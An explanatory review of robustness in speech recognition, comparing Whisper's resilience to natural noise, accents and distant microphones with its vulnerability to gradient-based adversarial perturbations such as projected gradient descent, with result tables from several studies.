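# Natural-noise robustness and adversarial robustness in weakly supervised speech recognition

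## Speech recognition and the two meanings of robustness

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) converts recorded speech into written text. Dictation, voice assistants and automatic captions all depend on it. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) trace the idea to Radio Rex, a toy dog of the 1920s that jumped forward when sound energy near 500 Hz released its spring. Modern recognizers are neural networks. Whisper, a well-known family of models that OpenAI released in 2022, copes well with accents, background noise and unfamiliar recordings. But someone who has a Whisper model's weights can compute a very quiet disturbance that ruins its transcripts. Researchers use "robustness" for both the ability to handle natural variation and the ability to resist such attacks, though the two require different measurements.

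### From sound to text

A digital recording is a list of numbers, called samples, each giving the air pressure at the microphone at one instant. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced Whisper, which uses audio with 16,000 samples a second, cut into 30-second segments. Each segment is therefore a list of 480,000 numbers.

Before the audio reaches the network, software converts it into a log-Mel spectrogram, a grid showing how much energy the sound has at each pitch and moment. The software measures the energy in 80 frequency bands over a 25-millisecond window (400 samples), takes the logarithm, then moves the window forward 10 milliseconds and repeats. The bands follow the Mel scale, which is finer at low pitches than at high ones, roughly as human hearing is. Thirty seconds of sound become about 3,000 columns of 80 numbers.

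The encoder, the first half of the network, turns these columns into a sequence of internal vectors, one for every 20 milliseconds. Its layers let each position draw on information from all the others, so the vector for an unclear syllable can reflect the sounds around it. The decoder then writes the text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It begins with special tokens for the language and the task (transcription or translation). At every step it gives each possible next token a probability, which depends on the encoder's output and on the tokens already written. For a recording $x$ and a transcript $y$ made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the probability of the whole transcript is the product

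$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_i p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, x).$$

Training adjusts the model's weights to lower a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the reference transcript. The loss falls as this probability rises.

Other recognizers have no such decoder. Models trained with connectionist temporal classification (CTC) predict a character, or a "blank", separately for each short frame of audio. A fixed rule then merges repeats and deletes blanks, so that "CC-A-TT" becomes "CAT". *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (Tabrej, Deb and colleagues, 2025) explains that a CTC model's prediction of one character does not depend on the earlier characters in its output. An encoder-decoder model, by contrast, learns which words tend to follow which, and a wrong early token can change everything after it.

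In both designs, every stage from the waveform to the loss is differentiable, so anyone with the weights can calculate how a tiny change in each of the 480,000 samples would raise or lower the loss. An attacker uses these gradients to adjust the sound, just as training uses gradients to adjust the weights.

Weak supervision is named for its labels, which are plentiful but imperfect. It lies between supervised and self-supervised training. In ordinary supervised training, people prepare or check the transcripts, which is slow and keeps datasets small. LibriSpeech, a standard collection of read audiobooks, holds about 1,000 hours. Self-supervised training, the method behind the wav2vec 2.0 models, starts with audio that has no transcripts and needs only a little labelled speech afterwards. Whisper, which is weakly supervised, was trained on 680,000 hours of audio paired with transcripts found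 on the web.

### Counting wrong words

The usual score for a recognizer is the word error rate (WER). A program lines up the machine's transcript with the correct one using as few edits as possible, then counts the substituted words ($S$), the deleted words ($D$) and the inserted words ($I$). With $N$ words in the correct transcript,

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N} \times 100\%.$$

Suppose the speaker said "the last train leaves the station at nine" and the machine wrote "the last rain it leaves the station nine". It substituted "rain" for "train", inserted "it" and dropped "at". Three errors over eight spoken words give a word error rate (WER) of 37.5%.

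The number of insertions has no upper limit, so WER can exceed 100% when the output contains extra words. If the speaker says "good morning" and the system transcribes "we will all be there by noon", there are two substitutions and five insertions for two spoken words, which gives a WER of 350%. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, measured a WER of 115% on one small Whisper model under attack.

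WER also counts harmless differences of style as errors. Radford and colleagues therefore standardized spelling and formatting before scoring, which cut the measured WER by up to half on several datasets. They warned that a normalizer built around Whisper's habits could favour Whisper. Comparisons between models within one study are therefore safer than comparisons between studies. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024), a test suite for recognizers, also subtracts the WER on clean speech from the WER on altered speech. The difference isolates the effect of the alteration, whereas raw WER also includes errors the model would have made anyway.

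### Measuring how much was added

A fair test also has to state the size of the disturbance. Write $x$ for the speech and $\delta$ for whatever someone adds to it, both as lists of samples. The norm $\|x\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared samples, a measure of overall amplitude. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels, is

$$\text{SNR} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{\|x\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}.$$

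Energy goes with the square of amplitude, which gives these conversions:

| SNR | Speech amplitude ÷ added amplitude | Speech energy ÷ added energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 1 | 1 |
| 20 dB | 10 | 100 |
| 40 dB | 100 | 10,000 |

A higher signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) means a quieter disturbance. At 0 dB the disturbance is as strong as the speech, as in a conversation beside a loud machine. At 40 dB its amplitude is a hundredth of the speech's.

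Some papers limit the largest single sample of $\delta$ (the max-norm, written $\|\delta\|_\infty$) instead of its total energy, and decibel figures based on this limit are not interchangeable with SNR. Speech reaches its peak only occasionally, while a perturbation under a max-norm limit can stay close to that limit throughout. The decibel gap between the same speech and perturbation is therefore usually larger when measured from peaks than from energies.

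### Three properties under one name

Olivier and Raj distinguish three properties that are all called robustness. The first is robustness to new datasets, as when a model trained on audiobooks is used on telephone calls, meetings or regional accents. The second is robustness to random or ambient noise, such as hiss, traffic or café chatter. The term natural robustness covers both, since nobody picks these conditions to defeat the model. The third, adversarial robustness, is robustness to perturbations that someone has optimized against the model.

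The default meaning of "robustness" has depended on the field. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) observed in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* that the word often meant adversarial robustness in work on images, while speech researchers concentrated on street noise, wind and background talk, which were widespread and unsolved problems. A speech paper and an image paper that both report a "robust" model may therefore have run entirely different tests.

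The difference is clearest in the quantity that each test estimates. Let $f$ be the recognizer, $L$ the loss, and $c$ a natural condition (a room, a microphone, a burst of noise) drawn from the range of conditions that users meet. Natural robustness means a low value of

$$R_{\text{nat}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, \mathbb{E}_{c}\, \big[ L(f(c(x)), y) \big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. Adversarial robustness means a low value of

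$$R_{\text{adv}}(\epsilon) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(f(x + \delta), y) \Big],$$

where $\epsilon$ is the size limit. Both expressions average over recordings. Within each recording, however, $R_{\text{nat}}$ averages over conditions, and $R_{\text{adv}}$ takes the single worst perturbation that fits within the limit.

In the second formula, the maximum is inside the average, so the attacker can tailor a new perturbation to each recording. Hendrycks and Dietterich put the optimization outside the average, which describes a single perturbation that must work for all inputs. Speech researchers call such a perturbation universal or utterance-agnostic. Finding one is harder for the attacker, so a model can look considerably better under this definition.

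A low average loss is weak evidence of a low maximum loss, because an average weights each failure by how often it occurs. If one perturbation in a billion within the limit ruins a transcript, with a loss of 1, and the rest do no harm, the average loss is a billionth and the maximum is 1. Even if a thousand random draws of noise all leave a transcript intact, one can conclude only with 95% confidence that fewer than about three draws in a thousand would spoil it. A harmful perturbation may still exist, and an attacker with gradients can search for it instead of drawing at random.

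Adversarial robustness also implies only limited robustness to natural noise. If a model's maximum loss within a perturbation limit is low, its loss is low under any noise within that limit. But café noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB has a hundred times the amplitude of a perturbation at 40 dB, so a model could in principle resist every 40 dB perturbation and still fail in a café. The limit doesn't cover accents either, because an accent is not a small addition to a waveform.

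Researchers can estimate average WER by sampling, but they cannot compute the maximum WER for a large network. Instead, they run an attack, usually projected gradient descent (PGD), and report the worst perturbation it finds. A high WER under attack proves that the model is weak, but a low WER may only mean that a stronger attack was needed to find a worse perturbation.

### What the attacker knows and wants

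A result about adversarial robustness holds only for a particular threat model, which is the stated set of assumptions about what the attacker knows and how they may change the audio. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients, while in a black-box attack they can only submit recordings and read the output. OpenAI published Whisper's weights, so anyone can have white-box access to the model.

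In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to cause any wrong transcript by raising the loss on the correct one. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to produce a particular sentence by lowering the loss on that sentence. Targeted attacks are much harder and need a different measure of success. Olivier and Raj count one as successful only if Whisper writes the target exactly and the SNR exceeds 30 dB. They measure untargeted attacks by WER against the correct transcript, with a higher WER meaning more damage.

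The threat model must also specify how the altered sound reaches the recognizer. Most studies feed the file in digitally. Playing it through a loudspeaker adds echoes, room noise and microphone distortion, which can destroy a finely tuned perturbation. Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, optimized perturbations to survive simulated rooms. Many of them produced the chosen phrase in simulation, but they almost never did when played in a real office. A model that fails a digital white-box test may therefore not be easy to fool across a room, although attacks through uploaded audio files don't need a loudspeaker.

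### From images to speech

Research on such attacks on deep networks began with images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier mislabel it, and found barely visible changes that worked on every network they tried. They named the altered images adversarial examples. Optimized changes to handwritten digits left none correctly classified, whereas random noise about 16 times as strong left 51% correctly classified even though it made the digits hardly readable.

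Speech recognition seemed more resistant at first. Early audio attacks produced arbitrary errors or could only steer a transcript toward similar-sounding phrases. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, removed that restriction. They took 100 clips from Common Voice, a crowdsourced speech collection, chose ten wrong sentences for each, and ran gradient-based optimization through all of DeepSpeech, a CTC recognizer. Every attempt succeeded, with a mean distortion of −31 dB. This figure compares the peak amplitude of the perturbation with that of the original clip, so it is not equivalent to an SNR of 31 dB. They also made DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as speech, and speech as silence. None of these examples worked when played aloud.

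*Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) extended targeted attacks to an encoder-decoder recognizer, again with complete success, on 1,000 recordings. Olivier and Raj studied Whisper's adversarial robustness in 2022. Attacks have since come to require less work. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes a move from perturbations optimized for one recording to universal acoustic prefixes, which are sounds that an attacker can add to the start of any recording, for instance to suppress the transcript.

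### Quiet does not mean inaudible

Whether people can hear the perturbation in these attacks depends on its frequencies as well as its size, because a loud sound hides quieter sounds at nearby frequencies, an effect called masking. Descriptions of the attacks often call a perturbation "imperceptible" only because its norm is small. *SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks on speech systems, points out that audio can sound jarring even when its difference from the original has a small norm.

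Listening tests support this. When Qin and colleagues asked people whether a clip contained any noise, 66% heard some in examples made by Carlini and Wagner's method, compared with 23% for perturbations shaped to lie under the masking threshold and 19% for untouched recordings. Ettenhofer and colleagues found that the ranking by SNR can reverse. Their ordinary attack averaged 22.7 dB, and listeners judged its examples clean 14% of the time. Their masked attack added far more energy, averaging 7.1 dB, yet listeners judged its examples clean 36% of the time. For untouched recordings, the figure was 82%. The gap between the two attacks is large, but the exact percentages deserve little weight because the 25 listeners were colleagues and friends using their own headphones or speakers.

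Many of the attacks on Whisper are quieter than this, at 35 to 45 dB. Olivier and Raj call them near-imperceptible. That is plausible at that level, but they report no listening test.

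## How training on web audio improved natural robustness

Radford and colleagues gave Whisper a standard encoder-decoder network so that they could credit its performance to the training data and not to a new design. Of Whisper's 680,000 hours of training audio, roughly 438,000 pair English speech with English transcripts, 117,000 cover 96 other languages, and 125,000 pair speech in other languages with English translations. Two earlier weakly supervised collections held 10,000 and 30,000 hours.

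### Filtering the text and leaving the sound alone

The developers kept audio of every quality because varied sound can make a model robust. Varied transcript quality has no such benefit, so they filtered the transcripts heavily.

Many transcripts on the web are the output of older speech recognizers. These often lack commas, question marks or paragraph breaks, or are entirely in capitals or lower case, and the developers wrote rules to find and remove them. They also compared the language of the speech with the language of the text. If the two differed, they kept pairs with English text as translation examples and dropped the rest. After training a first model, they ranked the data sources by the model's error rate on them and by size, and inspected the large sources with the highest error rates by hand. They found many transcripts that covered only part of the speech or were misaligned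 with it. Some errors remained. For example, the dataset listed 9,000 hours of Welsh speech with English translations, but most of it turned out to be English speech with English captions.

The developers then paired each 30-second segment with the words spoken in it. They kept about a tenth of the segments without speech and trained the model to output a "no speech" token for them. Training made only two to three passes over the data, so overfitting was a small concern, and the developers used no data augmentation for the original models. The only noise in training was what the web recordings already contained. For large-v2, a later version of the biggest model, the developers trained 2.5 times as long and added three regularization methods, including SpecAugment, which hides random blocks of each spectrogram.

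OpenAI did not release the dataset, so outsiders had to build their own to learn which filters mattered. Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoASR*, gathered 3 million hours of English web audio with transcripts and trained a 39-million-parameter model on differently filtered versions of it. They measured the average WER over 14 test sets:

| Transcripts kept | Hours | Average WER |
|---|---|---|
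| All pairs with English speech and English text | 2,010,447 | 37.2% |
| Only those in mixed case | 1,367,506 | 32.4% |
| Only those without repeated lines | 1,207,676 | 22.7% |
| Only those without repeated lines and not mostly in capitals | 1,139,722 | 21.9% |
| Only those close to a machine transcript of the same audio | 908,923 | 20.7% |

Discarding more than half the audio cut errors by 44%. The most effective single filter in the table checked the uploaded transcript against a machine transcript. Machine transcripts miss words, but they follow the speech, so a large disagreement usually means the uploaded text is not a transcript of that audio.

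### Two models with the same score on audiobooks

A model with few errors on unfamiliar speech may simply be a better recognizer everywhere. Effective robustness is meant to separate the two. Researchers take a group of ordinary models, plot each one's WER on a reference dataset against its average WER on unfamiliar datasets, and fit a curve $\beta$ through the points. For a new model $f$, effective robustness is the predicted error minus the actual error:

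$$\rho(f) = \beta\big(\text{WER}_{\text{ref}}(f)\big) - \text{WER}_{\text{new}}(f).$$

Radford and colleagues illustrate effective robustness with two models that both have a 2.7% word error rate on the reference set, LibriSpeech's clean test recordings. The first, wav2vec 2.0 Large, was fine-tuned on LibriSpeech's audiobooks. The second, Whisper large-v2, was not trained on LibriSpeech or any of the other test collections. Over 13 other English test sets, wav2vec 2.0 averages 29.3% and Whisper 12.8%. If wav2vec 2.0 stands in for the fitted curve, Whisper's effective robustness is 16.5 points.

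| Test set | Kind of speech | wav2vec 2.0 Large | Whisper large-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech clean | Audiobooks | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| LibriSpeech other | Harder audiobooks | 6.2% | 5.2% |
| Common Voice | Volunteers reading aloud, many accents | 29.9% | 9.0% |
| CORAAL | Interviews in African American English | 35.6% | 16.2% |
| Switchboard | Telephone conversation | 28.3% | 13.8% |
| CallHome | Telephone conversation | 34.8% | 17.6% |
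| CHiME-6 | Dinner parties, microphones at the speakers' ears | 65.8% | 25.5% |
| AMI, headsets | Meetings, a microphone on each speaker | 37.0% | 16.9% |
| AMI, distant | Meetings, one microphone across the room | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Average | The 13 sets other than LibriSpeech clean | 29.3% | 12.8% |

Whisper makes about half as many errors as wav2vec 2.0, or fewer, on every row except the audiobooks. But distant speech is still difficult to recognize. The two AMI rows come from the same collection of meetings, and Whisper's error rate more than doubles when the speech is recorded by a microphone across the room instead of by headsets.

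Robustness to accents is also less certain than it appears from the Common Voice row. Radford and colleagues tested their models on VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches with a separate test set of accented English. WER on the ordinary English set falls from 11.6% with the smallest multilingual Whisper model to 7.0% with large-v2, but on the accented set it falls only from 18.8% to 18.6%.

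The two models differ in design as well as data, since wav2vec 2.0 is a CTC model and Whisper has a decoder that also models language. Radford and colleagues suspect that the decoder accounts for part of the robustness, but the other results they list point mainly to the data. An encoder-decoder model trained only on LibriSpeech averages 38.3% over the same 13 sets, worse than wav2vec 2.0. A CTC model from NVIDIA, trained on a mixture of datasets, averages 12.0%, slightly better than Whisper. That mixture may well have included training recordings from some of the test collections, which would give NVIDIA's model an advantage. Its result still shows that a model can do well on all this speech without Whisper's decoder. The augmentation in large-v2 doesn't explain much either, because the original large model was trained without augmentation and averages 12.9%.

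The 16.5-point gap depends on the choice of reference. Wav2vec 2.0 was trained on LibriSpeech and Whisper was not, so their matching scores of 2.7% don't measure quite the same ability. If Common Voice were the reference, the model closest to Whisper would be the NVIDIA model, and the gap would almost disappear. Effective robustness therefore depends a good deal on how narrow LibriSpeech training is, as well as on how good Whisper is.

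Comparing Whisper with human transcribers avoids this problem. Radford and colleagues sent 25 recordings of broadcasts, calls and meetings to five professional transcription services. The four that relied entirely on people beat Whisper by only a fraction of a percentage point, and the fifth, which gave its transcribers computer assistance, beat it by 1.15 points.

### Adding hiss and pub chatter

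Those datasets differ in accent, vocabulary, microphone and noise all at once. To vary noise alone, Radford and colleagues added either white noise (a steady hiss) or pub noise (the murmur and indistinct talk of a crowded room) to the clean LibriSpeech test recordings. They compared Whisper with 14 other models. Twelve of these were pre-trained or fine-tuned on LibriSpeech, and the other two were NVIDIA models trained on a mixture that included it.

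At an SNR of 40 dB, many of the other models beat Whisper, as expected on recordings that resemble their training data. As the noise grows, their error rates climb faster than Whisper's. The NVIDIA models are the best in light noise, but in pub noise below an SNR of 10 dB, all 14 of the other models do worse than Whisper. The second-best model in light noise, which was fine-tuned only on LibriSpeech, deteriorates even faster.

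Whisper's advantage is clearest with pub noise. This fits the idea that the advantage comes from its training data, because people post many videos recorded in noisy rooms and very few with white noise behind the speech.

### Background sound inside Whisper's encoder

Gong, Khurana and colleagues (2023), in *Whisper-AT*, found that Whisper's encoder keeps information about background sound. Researchers have often designed recognizers to strip this information out in the encoder, so that the decoder receives only speech.

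They froze the model and fed it ESC-50, a collection of 2,000 five-second clips of everyday sounds in 50 classes, such as rain or a car horn. They then trained a linear classifier on the internal vectors from each of the encoder's 32 layers to identify the sound, a method called probing. A linear classifier can only weight and add its inputs, so if it succeeds, the vectors already contained information about the sound in an accessible form.

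Such a classifier picked the right class 87.0% of the time using only Whisper's last layer, compared with 2% for guessing. With a learned mix of all the layers, accuracy was 90.2% for Whisper, 82.2% for HuBERT X-Large (a self-supervised model) and 78.5% for a version of wav2vec 2.0 built for robustness. Whisper kept information about the sound even in its deepest layers, while the other recognizers held less of it in each deeper layer. Whisper's training never included labels for background sounds.

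Gong and colleagues then checked whether the two abilities go together. They mixed each class of sound into speech at −10 dB, where the noise has ten times the energy of the speech, and measured how far Whisper's WER rose above its level at 20 dB. WER tended to rise less for sounds that the classifier could identify well. Most sounds that it identified poorly raised WER a lot, but so did some easily identified ones, probably because they overlap heavily with speech. They conclude that Whisper encodes the type of noise and then transcribes the speech conditionally on it.

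The evidence for that last step is indirect. Probing shows that the vectors contain information about the noise, but not whether the decoder uses it. The link across sound classes could also have a common cause, since a sound quite unlike speech is both easy to identify and easy to separate from speech. A stronger test would erase the noise information from the vectors and see whether transcription in noise gets worse. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) ran a similar erasure test on speech language models, which take audio directly and answer in text, but erased information about the words rather than the noise. Gong and colleagues don't claim that removing noise is a bad strategy, and think it may suit self-supervised models and small datasets better.

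### More hours or more variety

To find out how much of Whisper's robustness came from the quantity of training data, Radford and colleagues trained medium-sized models on subsets of the data and tested them on 12 English datasets and on many other languages.

| Hours of training audio | Average English WER | Average multilingual WER |
|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% | 92.4% |
| 6,811 | 19.6% | 72.7% |
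| 13,621 | 14.4% | 56.6% |
| 27,243 | 12.3% | 45.0% |
| 54,486 | 10.9% | 36.4% |
| 681,070 | 9.9% | 29.2% |

Increasing the training data sixteenfold, from 3,405 to 54,486 hours, removed almost two thirds of the English errors. The next increase, more than twelvefold, lowered the error rate by another percentage point. Radford and colleagues suggest that the models may have been too small or trained too briefly to exploit the full set, or that English recognition may be nearing the human error rate, below which there is little left to gain. The experiment mostly varied the quantity of data, since each subset came from the same collection and even the smaller ones contained many kinds of speaker and recording.

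Other languages had more to gain. Comparing languages within the full dataset, Radford and colleagues found that WER halves for every sixteenfold increase in a language's training hours $H$, or

$$\text{WER} \propto H^{-1/4}.$$

The amount of training data per language explained 83% of the variation in word error rate between languages (both on logarithmic scales). Most of Whisper's languages had under 1,000 hours, so adding data could improve recognition in those languages considerably.

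Later work with open data has found the same flattening in English. Ngo and colleagues trained a 74-million-parameter model on portions of their filtered collection, from about 50,000 hours to 1 million, while holding constant the total amount of audio processed. Twenty times as many hours lowered WER by only 2.1 points on short recordings and 0.6 on long ones, though they warn that the model may have been too small to benefit. Their larger models, which use Whisper's architecture, come within about one point of the equivalent Whisper models on average, on both short and long recordings, and show similar effective robustness. Whisper's robustness evidently did not depend on anything unique to OpenAI's private collection.

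The variety of training audio seems to matter more than the number of hours. *Reproducing Whisper-Style Training Using an Open-Source Toolkit and Publicly Available Data* (2023) introduced OWSM, an open family of models trained in the same way as Whisper but on public datasets. *OWSM v3.1* (2024) got better results from the same amount of data by using a better encoder, but its developers listed the unchanged data as a limitation. In *OWLS*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) varied the data while keeping the model at 1 billion parameters. When they increased the data from 11,250 to 180,000 hours by sampling more of the same 25 public collections, recognition of several languages, including Korean, Polish and Dutch, stopped improving after about 22,000 hours. It improved a great deal when they added another 180,000 hours from a new source, YouTube. This last step changed both the source and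 the quantity, but more hours from the old sources had done little for these languages, so the new source is the more likely cause.

Ngo and colleagues tested the value of web audio more directly. They trained one model on their own web data and another on OWSM's English data, which comes from academic collections. Both models processed the same number of hours of audio. The model trained on academic data did almost as well on average, partly because its data included training recordings from several of the test collections. The model trained on web audio made fewer errors on CHiME-6 and CORAAL, which were not in the academic data.

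Further progress has been uneven across OpenAI's updates. Ngo and colleagues measured an average error rate over 14 English test sets of 12.1% for large-v2 and 11.7% for large-v3. The error rate fell from 36.4% to 34.2% on AMI's distant-microphone recordings, but rose from 16.2% to 18.7% on CORAAL and from 7.3% to 9.5% on VoxPopuli.

The reasons for filtering have also changed. In *YODAS v3*, Chen, Takamichi and colleagues (2026) released 1.1 million hours of YouTube audio in 147 languages, the largest open speech dataset so far. People wrote only 3.7% of its subtitles, and YouTube's own recognizer produced the rest. Under Whisper's rules, most of this text would count as contamination. Yet when they trained recognizers for seven languages, discarding the transcripts that matched the audio least well made results worse in six of them. The exception was English, where moderate filtering lowered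 WER from 15.9% to 15.3%. They think automatic subtitles have become good enough. The test was mild, because they started from an already trained model and had first removed pairs whose language didn't match.

### Where recognizers still fail in 2026

The leading recognizers now perform almost equally well on quiet, close speech. Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026), in *FFASR*, recorded new sentences in an echo-free chamber, so the recordings could not have been in any model's training data, and simulated how they would sound in 14 furnished rooms. On the chamber recordings, the 15 leading systems had error rates between 3.8% and 5.4%. For speech heard from across a room with little background noise, the average was 10.1%. At an SNR between −2 and 6 dB, it was 41.3%, ranging from 28.4% for the best system to 57.0% for the worst. Error rates in simulated rooms differed from those based on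 real office measurements by only 1.3 points on average, so the simulation is probably a fair guide.

Newer systems can lose more accuracy in noise than those built on Whisper. Billa compared four speech language models with pipelines in which Whisper large-v3 transcribes the audio and a text model answers a question about the transcript. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was ahead on quiet audio, with 90.4% accuracy at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative. With several people talking in the background at 0 dB, its accuracy fell to 80.2%, while a Whisper pipeline lost 2.6 points. The voices were synthetic, and the scores measure the accuracy of the answers, not the transcripts.

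Accents still produce large differences even without noise. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (2026), a CTC model tested on clean English sentences read by non-native speakers had a WER of 2.4% for those whose first language was Hindi and 18.1% for those whose first language was Vietnamese. *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) gives error rates on the developers' internal test of accented English dialogue of 16.1% for their 1.7-billion-parameter model, 21.3% for Whisper large-v3 and 28.6% for OpenAI's newer GPT-4o-Transcribe. The developers chose the test, so the ranking may favor their model, but all three error rates are high.

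Noise between stretches of speech can make recognizers write words that nobody said. In *Back to Basics*, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) inserted three or five bursts of steady noise, each lasting 0.2 or 0.4 seconds, between stretches of speech, leaving the words intact. Across seven widely used recognizers, average WER rose from 4.1% to 6.7% on English sentences read aloud, but from 19.9% to 87.6% on English conversation. In Japanese and Korean conversation, the average error rate, counted in characters, rose to about 140%. A rate that high means recognizers added a great deal of text that nobody had said. One or two systems that fail badly can dominate such an average, so not all seven necessarily behave this way.

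Whisper also produces made-up sentences when there is no speech (*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, 2026), even though its training data included silent segments. Whisper large-v3 still has about 4.6 million downloads a month, eight times as many as NVIDIA's newer Parakeet model. Some developers also train new recognizers on Whisper's transcripts, so these errors can carry over to their models.

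## The same models under random noise and under optimized perturbations

Whisper's error rate rises more slowly under random noise than those of most other recognizers. Olivier and Raj tested whether the same is true of noise optimized against the model. In a study posted in October 2022 and revised in August 2023, they gave ten recognizers the same recordings untouched, mixed with loud random noise, and altered by quiet perturbations computed from each model's own gradients.

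### How projected gradient descent works

Their untargeted attack was projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker keeps the model $f$ fixed and searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that most increases the loss $L$ on the correct transcript $y$ of a recording $x$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} L(f(x+\delta), y), \qquad \epsilon = \frac{\|x\|_2}{10^{\text{SNR}/20}}.$$

The second formula turns a chosen SNR into a size limit $\epsilon$ for each recording, as Olivier and Raj (2022) explained in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, an earlier study using the same software. A loud recording therefore gets a higher limit than a quiet one.

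The search runs as follows:

1. Start with a perturbation of zero, or with very faint random noise.
2. Run the model on $x + \delta$ and compute the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to $\delta$.
3. Take a step of length $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest: $\delta' = \delta + \alpha\, g / \|g\|_2$.
4. If $\delta'$ is over the limit, shrink it until it fits: $\delta = \delta' \cdot \min(1,\ \epsilon / \|\delta'\|_2)$. This is the projection.
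5. Go back to step 2.

Olivier and Raj ran 200 rounds with $\alpha = 0.1\epsilon$. A perturbation can reach its full size in ten steps, so for most of the run the attack changes the perturbation's shape rather than its loudness. The run takes about two minutes on one A100 GPU for Whisper medium and a typical recording.

Other studies use a max-norm limit, which changes the steps slightly. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, write that version of PGD as

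$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y))\big),$$

where $x_t$ is the altered recording after $t$ steps. Every sample moves up or down by the same amount $\alpha$, depending only on the sign of its gradient. The projection $\Pi$ then brings back any sample that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value.

Both versions raise the loss, which is only a stand-in for the word error rate. The loss measures how probable each correct token is when all the earlier tokens are correct, but in normal use some of them may be wrong. Olivier and Raj therefore let each model transcribe the finished audio normally, using a search that kept the five most probable partial transcripts at each step, and counted the errors.

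### Loud hiss and a faint perturbation

The experiments used 75 recordings from LibriSpeech's clean test set and ten recognizers. Nine were Whisper models, from 39 million to 1.55 billion parameters. Four of these, with names ending in ".en", were trained only on the English part of Whisper's data, and the other five are multilingual. The tenth recognizer, from the open-source speech toolkit SpeechBrain, is an encoder-decoder transformer like Whisper but was trained on LibriSpeech.

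The random noise was white noise at 0 dB. The PGD perturbations had SNRs of 35 and 40 dB. (The description of the settings gives 30 dB for the louder attack, but the results give 35.) The table shows word error rates on the same recordings.

| Model | Parameters | Clean | White noise, 0 dB | PGD, 35 dB | PGD, 40 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 165M | 2.4% | 89.1% | 75.9% | 63.2% |
| Whisper tiny.en | 39M | 3.4% | 89.6% | 99.0% | 87.8% |
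| Whisper base.en | 74M | 3.0% | 64.7% | 92.8% | 81.7% |
| Whisper small.en | 244M | 1.9% | 46.1% | 67.2% | 53.9% |
| Whisper medium.en | 769M | 1.7% | 40.3% | 52.9% | 39.3% |
| Whisper tiny | 39M | 5.8% | 93.2% | 103% | 96.1% |
| Whisper base | 74M | 3.4% | 77.9% | 90.3% | 80.4% |
| Whisper small | 244M | 2.0% | 52.0% | 75.4% | 61.5% |
| Whisper medium | 769M | 1.5% | 36.5% | 49.5% | 38.9% |
| Whisper large | 1,550M | 1.6% | 32.6% | 45.3% | 34.1% |

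The quieter attack raises the error rate of even the most resistant model, Whisper large, from 1.6% to 34.1%. The louder attack, at 35 dB, raises every Whisper model's error rate to at least about 45%, which Olivier and Raj say would be unsatisfactory for captions.

In the row for medium.en, white noise at 0 dB, which has as much energy as the speech, gives an error rate of 40.3%. A PGD perturbation at 40 dB has one ten-thousandth of that energy and gives an error rate of 39.3%. It needs so little energy because the search concentrates it on the changes to which the model is most sensitive. For seven of the other eight Whisper models, the perturbation at 40 dB raises the error rate more than the white noise does. The exception is tiny.en, for which the two error rates are within two points of each other.

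### Random and optimized noise at the same level

Olivier and Raj compared a loud random noise with a quiet optimized one. They didn't measure random noise at 40 dB, so their table doesn't show how much of the damage at that level any noise would cause. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) supplied this control in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*. They took 1,000 recordings from the same test set, spread evenly across its speakers, scaled each one so that its loudest sample had a value of 1, and limited how much any sample could change. The random noise changed each sample by an arbitrary amount within the limit, while PGD used 100 steps to choose the amounts.

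| Limit per sample | Whisper base, random | Whisper base, PGD | wav2vec 2.0 base, random | wav2vec 2.0 base, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 5.25% | 5.25% | 3.94% | 3.94% |
| 0.0001 | 5.28% | 6.75% | 3.89% | 5.77% |
| 0.001 | 5.21% | 38.46% | 3.89% | 10.06% |
| 0.005 | 5.51% | 76.78% | 4.02% | 17.38% |
| 0.01 | 5.60% | 82.09% | 4.43% | 23.23% |
| 0.02 | 6.14% | 95.52% | 5.23% | 34.12% |

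At a limit of 0.005, random noise adds about a quarter of a point to Whisper's error rate, and PGD adds more than 71 points. PESQ, a program that predicts how listeners would rate speech quality, gives similar scores to the audio with random noise (2.97) and the attacked audio (2.85), compared with 4.64 for clean speech. The attack therefore doesn't succeed by distorting the speech much more than the noise does.

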